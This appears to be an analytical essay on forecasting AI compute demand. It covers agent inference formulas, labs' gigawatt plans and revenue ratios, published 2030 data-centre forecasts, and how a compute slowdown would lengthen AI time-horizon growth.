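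AI agents are adding a new kind of research demand for computing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. That pace can't last long, since it would multiply use by about 4,000 in a year, but forecasts that count only customers' inference will leave this demand out.

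### A formula for inference

The number of chips needed to serve customers is:

H100e = (users × tasks per day × tokens per task × calculation per token) ÷ (86,400 × speed × utilisation)

A day has 86,400 seconds, and one H100e does about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Reading or producing a token takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter the model uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

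If 15 million software developers each gave an agent 50 tasks a day, serving them would take about 2.2 million H100e, or 1.8 GW of IT load at Stargate Abilene's 810 watts per H100e. This estimate assumes that the agent completes each task in 20 steps, reading 24,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at every step, so a task takes 500,000 tokens. It also assumes that the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and that the chips run at 20% of their peak speed.

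These assumptions are high but plausible. About 47% of the world's roughly 30 million developers used AI daily in 2025, according to the survey and workforce figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. That is about 24 million each per day, close to the 25 million in this example.

| Change to the example | H100e needed | IT load |
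|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 million | 1.8 GW |
| The model writes 5,000 extra reasoning tokens at each step | 2.6 million | 2.1 GW |
| Agents take twice as many steps and read twice as much at each | 8.5 million | 6.9 GW |
| Calculation per token falls by three-quarters | 0.5 million | 0.4 GW |
| Calculation falls by three-quarters and use triples | 1.6 million | 1.3 GW |
| Calculation falls by three-quarters and use rises sixfold | 3.3 million | 2.6 GW |
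| Peak demand is three times the average | 6.5 million | 5.3 GW |

Agents add so much to the need for computing because they repeatedly reprocess their earlier work. As a task gets longer, the number of steps and the amount of text processed at each step both grow, so doubling the steps can almost quadruple the tokens. Providers avoid some of this repeated processing by storing earlier results.

Longer reasoning adds little to the total in this example because the agent already reads so many tokens. But if a chatbot answers a 1,000-token question in 500 tokens, another 10,000 tokens of reasoning raise the total nearly eightfold.

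Cheaper tokens can raise or lower the need for chips, depending on the price elasticity of demand, which is how strongly use responds to price. The need rises only when elasticity is above one. If cutting the computation per token by three-quarters lowers the price by the same proportion, an elasticity of 0.8 roughly triples use, so the provider needs fewer chips than before. An elasticity of 1.3 raises use about sixfold, so the provider needs more.

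Axios reported in April 2026 that usage was rising faster than costs were falling, which suggests a price elasticity of demand above one. The later slowdown in business spending suggests the opposite. Neither measures elasticity reliably, because models also improved during the year, and customers would have used better models more at any price. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. But customers often switch to better models, so the computing needed for an average token falls much less.

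### Why memory changes the answer

Utilisation depends heavily on how many people a provider can serve at once. A model first reads the whole prompt in parallel, which depends mostly on how fast the chips can calculate. It then writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory. When a provider serves many users together, they can share each fetch.

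Epoch AI estimated how long Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, takes to serve users on a GB200 NVL72 rack. It assumed that each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. For B users, calculation takes about 1.5 × B milliseconds and moving data takes 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. The two can overlap, so the slower one determines the total time.

The rack takes 0.92 seconds to write 100,000 tokens for 100 users and 1.3 seconds to write 869,000 tokens for 869 users, which is about six times as many tokens per second. Beyond 869 users, calculation speed limits output, so adding users only makes everyone wait longer.

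Epoch AI then adjusted the theory to match 111 real tests, which suggested that chips reach about 65% of their peak calculating speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. It concluded that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate between 500 million tokens per second, for prompts of 128,000 tokens, and 20 billion, for prompts of 8,000.

At Epoch AI's rate for 25,000-token prompts, the 15 million developers would need about 240,000 H100e, a ninth of the 2.2 million calculated above. The estimate is lower because Kimi uses about a third as many parameters per token as the model in the example, and because Epoch AI assumes lower precision and better use of the chips. Reasonable differences in engineering assumptions alone can therefore change an inference forecast nearly tenfold.

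Growth rates are somewhat easier to compare. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed by Google and by the whole industry was growing about tenfold. It concluded that a shortage was probably near, especially for agents.

Token use and capacity can't both keep growing at these rates for long unless something else changes, because the number of tokens per unit of capacity would almost triple every year. Smaller models and stored prompts can close part of the gap, and higher prices would discourage some use. Falling rents in November suggest that capacity had caught up for a while, at least at the prices sellers were asking.

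Market forecasts show much slower growth. Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) projects that spending on managed inference will grow from $23.1 billion in 2025 to $106.8 billion in 2030, about 36% a year. The whole market it covers, including training, reaches only $149 billion in 2030. OpenAI alone plans to spend more than that a year on average from 2027 to 2030, so Futurum must be measuring a small part of the industry. Its forecast is evidence that inference will take a growing share of spending, but not of how many chips the world will need.

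### Working backwards from revenue

A quicker method skips tokens and starts with the revenue a lab expects:

gigawatts = revenue × compute spending per dollar of revenue ÷ cost per gigawatt-year

Suppose a lab expects $200 billion of revenue in 2028. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that ratio the lab would spend $116 billion, which buys 8 GW at $15 billion per gigawatt-year or 13 GW at $9 billion. OpenAI spent about $1.25 per dollar of revenue in 2025. At that ratio the lab would spend about $250 billion, which buys 17 to 28 GW at the same prices.

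Dean's forecast shows that revenue and compute costs can be predictable even when the ratio of training to inference isn't. Dean forecast that the leading lab would have $14 billion in revenue and $16 billion in compute costs in 2025. OpenAI's reported revenue was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and its compute bill was $16.3 billion. For 2026, Dean forecast $45 billion in revenue and $40 billion in compute costs. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion, somewhat more than the forecast.

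An analyst can also run the method in reverse, forecasting revenue from contracted capacity. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 GW, a goal it had first set for 2029, and an analyst could multiply that capacity by revenue per gigawatt to forecast OpenAI's sales. 22V Research similarly derives Anthropic's revenue growth from contracted capacity, taking demand "as a given". Using such a forecast as evidence that the capacity is needed would be circular.

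Elon Musk's target for SpaceX's AI business has the same weakness. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* reports a goal of 10 GW and up to $500 billion in revenue, or up to $50 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic was earning about $15 billion to $26 billion a year per gigawatt in the third quarter, if its compute bill paid for roughly 2.6 to 4.4 GW at the same two prices.

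### What the labs plan to have

OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its capacity would grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The factor would be 2.3 for 10 GW and 2.8 for 15 GW.

Growth would then slow sharply, to about 36% a year, from 12 GW at the end of 2027 to 30 GW at the end of 2030. A plan that far ahead may be cautious, but it doesn't support forecasts in which OpenAI keeps tripling its power capacity every year.

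22V Research estimates from Anthropic's deals that the company had about 2 GW of computing capacity at the beginning of 2026 and should have more than 30 GW by the end of the decade. Broadcom expects to supply 5 GW of Anthropic's demand in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. An agreement with Amazon covers up to another 5 GW, of which Anthropic expected nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026.

The labs revise these plans often. AI Productivity put OpenAI's planned compute spending through 2030 at about $600 billion, and the figure has since risen to $750 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI was discussing changes to its 2027 expectations, after candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won US elections.

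OpenAI executive Sachin Katti said in The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters* that forecasting is difficult because data centers take about three years to build, while the company's needs change every three months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a target of eventually adding a gigawatt every week. That would be 52 GW a year, about as much as the most optimistic forecast for the whole world in 2027, so it is better to treat the target as an ambition than as a forecast of demand.

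### Planning for slow growth

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. Anthropic saw about a 90% chance that demand would exceed that scenario. It wanted to be able to pay for its capacity even if growth was weak.

Economists have a standard formula for this kind of choice, known as the newsvendor problem because a newspaper seller must also buy stock before knowing demand:

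best percentile = loss per missing unit ÷ (loss per missing unit + loss per unused unit)

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned about $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute. At that rate, each dollar of compute it lacks costs it roughly 72 cents in profit, and each dollar of compute it buys but doesn't use costs it a dollar. The formula then gives the 42nd percentile. Planning at the 10th percentile makes sense only if an unused dollar of compute is nine times as harmful as a missing one, which is plausible only if buying too much could bankrupt the company rather than just give it a bad year.

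Demand in early 2026 was far above the low case. In May Amodei said Anthropic could grow 80-fold that year, according to a New York Times report quoted by Parekh. Anthropic had to limit its customers' use and rent short-term capacity at high prices. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argued that underestimating demand would hurt Anthropic. Amodei had accused unnamed rivals of "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and conceded that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of them.

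Anthropic may no longer plan so cautiously. Its commitments average $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If compute continued to take 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in revenue to pay for them, nearly three times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Some of the commitments are conditional, which lowers the requirement. But if $200 billion is near the 10th percentile of Anthropic's revenue forecast, the company must consider growth that fast about 90% likely.

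### Forecasts for 2030

Published forecasts for data centres in 2030 differ partly because some are for electricity use and others are for power capacity. In the International Energy Agency's April 2025 base case, the world's data centres use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 GW. If they drew 60% of their full capacity on average, that capacity would be 180 GW, close to the 200 GW that the property company JLL forecast in January 2026.

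In April 2025, the consultancy McKinsey forecast 219 GW of data-centre demand, including 156 GW for AI, at a total cost of almost $7 trillion. A sponsored article in The Information gives the forecast as 156 GW of data-centre demand for almost $7 trillion. Dividing that cost by 156 GW overstates the cost per gigawatt of AI capacity, because the $7 trillion also covers data centres for other uses.

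The Information also compares forecasts by JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs of 100 GW or more in the United States with RAND's figure of over 300 GW. However, RAND's January 2025 estimate of 327 GW covers the whole world and assumes that chip supply keeps growing exponentially.

| Forecaster | Area | AI or all data centres | Demand or capacity | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA (April 2025) | World | All | Demand, average power | 108 GW |
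| McKinsey (April 2025) | World | AI | Demand for capacity | 156 GW |
| McKinsey (April 2025) | World | All | Demand for capacity | 219 GW |
| JLL (January 2026) | World | All | Capacity | 200 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI (August 2025) | World | AI | Capacity | Over 100 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI (August 2025) | United States | AI | Capacity | Over 50 GW |
| JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs | United States | AI | Capacity | 100 GW or more |
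| RAND (January 2025) | World | AI | Demand, if chip growth continues | 327 GW |
| SemiAnalysis (June 2026) | United States | All | Capacity added from 2026 to 2030 | About 240 GW |

The last figure assumes that SemiAnalysis's yearly additions grow at a steady rate from 21 GW to 84 GW. Anthropic has estimated that the US AI sector needs at least 50 GW "over the next several years". It was arguing for faster construction, so it had no reason to choose a low number.

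Several older forecasts now look too low. JLL expected the world to add almost 100 GW between 2026 and 2030. Morgan Stanley's forecast that 32 GW will be added in 2027 implies additions of about 22 GW in 2026, so more than half of JLL's five-year total would arrive in the first two years. The 100 GW that EPRI and Epoch AI forecast for AI could arrive in 2028. RAND's figure is still possible, but only if additions keep growing quickly for the rest of the decade.

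### How much room the labs have to grow

Frontier labs have been able to grow faster than the world's supply of AI compute because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI calls the rest their headroom. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% and their computing quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third a year:

share after n years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ⁿ

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, the labs can grow only about as fast as supply. The five best-resourced labs together would reach that limit much sooner. They had perhaps 45% of total operating capacity at the end of 2025, and if their share grew at the same relative rate, it would reach 80% in two years.

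The labs' plans are one test of this argument. In the table, world capacity grows by 22 GW in 2026, then by 40 GW a year from 2027 on.

| End of | OpenAI and Anthropic | World AI capacity | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.3 GW (disclosed and estimated) | 20 to 30 GW (estimate) | 11% to 17% |
| 2026 | 10 to 12 GW (outside forecasts) | 42 to 52 GW (forecast) | 19% to 29% |
| 2027 | About 21.5 GW (plan and estimate) | 82 to 92 GW (forecast) | 23% to 26% |
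| 2030 | About 60 GW (plan and estimate) | 202 to 212 GW (assumption) | 28% to 30% |

In 2026 the two labs' share probably grew by considerably more than a third. Anthropic's compute spending grew about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth in new chip capacity. So the first part of Epoch AI's argument has held up well.

In the later years, by contrast, the labs' current plans would take them to only about 30% of the total, even if the world stopped increasing its yearly additions after 2027. They would still have headroom, though much of it would be under contract to other customers. Their growth would slow anyway because they plan to buy capacity less quickly. If they raise their plans, as they have before, headroom will matter again.

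Epoch AI calculates that once the labs run out of headroom, keeping up the earlier pace of fourfold annual growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach at least $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Slower spending growth wouldn't stop progress, because even a constant budget adds chips each year, and each new generation does more per dollar.

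### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a compute slowdown would affect models' time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

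Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and researchers improve those algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Since time horizons and R&D compute both grew at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple rule:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

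These are logarithmic growth rates, so halving one doubles the doubling time. For OpenAI, the two had grown at nearly the same rate.

To check the theory, Whitfill and colleagues looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same training methods. Time horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute on logarithmic scales, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute reduced the flattening and raised the share of variation explained to 95%. Two families aren't much evidence, and most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

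They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections at the time, in which compute growth slowed from about 2028. Under those projections, models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay would be seven years if models had to complete the tasks 80% of the time. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

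OpenAI's newer plans imply a similar slowdown. If power grows 36% a year after 2027 and efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, computing grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year. By the rule, time horizons would then double about every 13 months instead of every seven. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, would take three years and eight months instead of two years.

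*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks, proposes a method intended to improve time horizon estimates, and questions when time horizons are useful. A different estimate of past growth would change the length of the delay, but under the rule a slowdown in compute would still cause one.

Progress has changed speed without a matching change in training compute, which is a stronger reason for doubt. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models that don't reason. The compute used in frontier training runs grew about fivefold a year throughout. Another method as important as reasoning could offset much of a slowdown in compute, and the rule can't be used to predict one.

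The rule also assumes that research is limited by compute and not by labour. Whitfill and colleagues show that if both matter, algorithms improve at a rate that depends on a weighted average of growth in experimental compute and growth in researchers' labour. If AI agents supply more and more of that labour, progress will slow less than compute growth does. But the agents run on the same chips as the experiments, so a lab short of compute would have to divide it between them.
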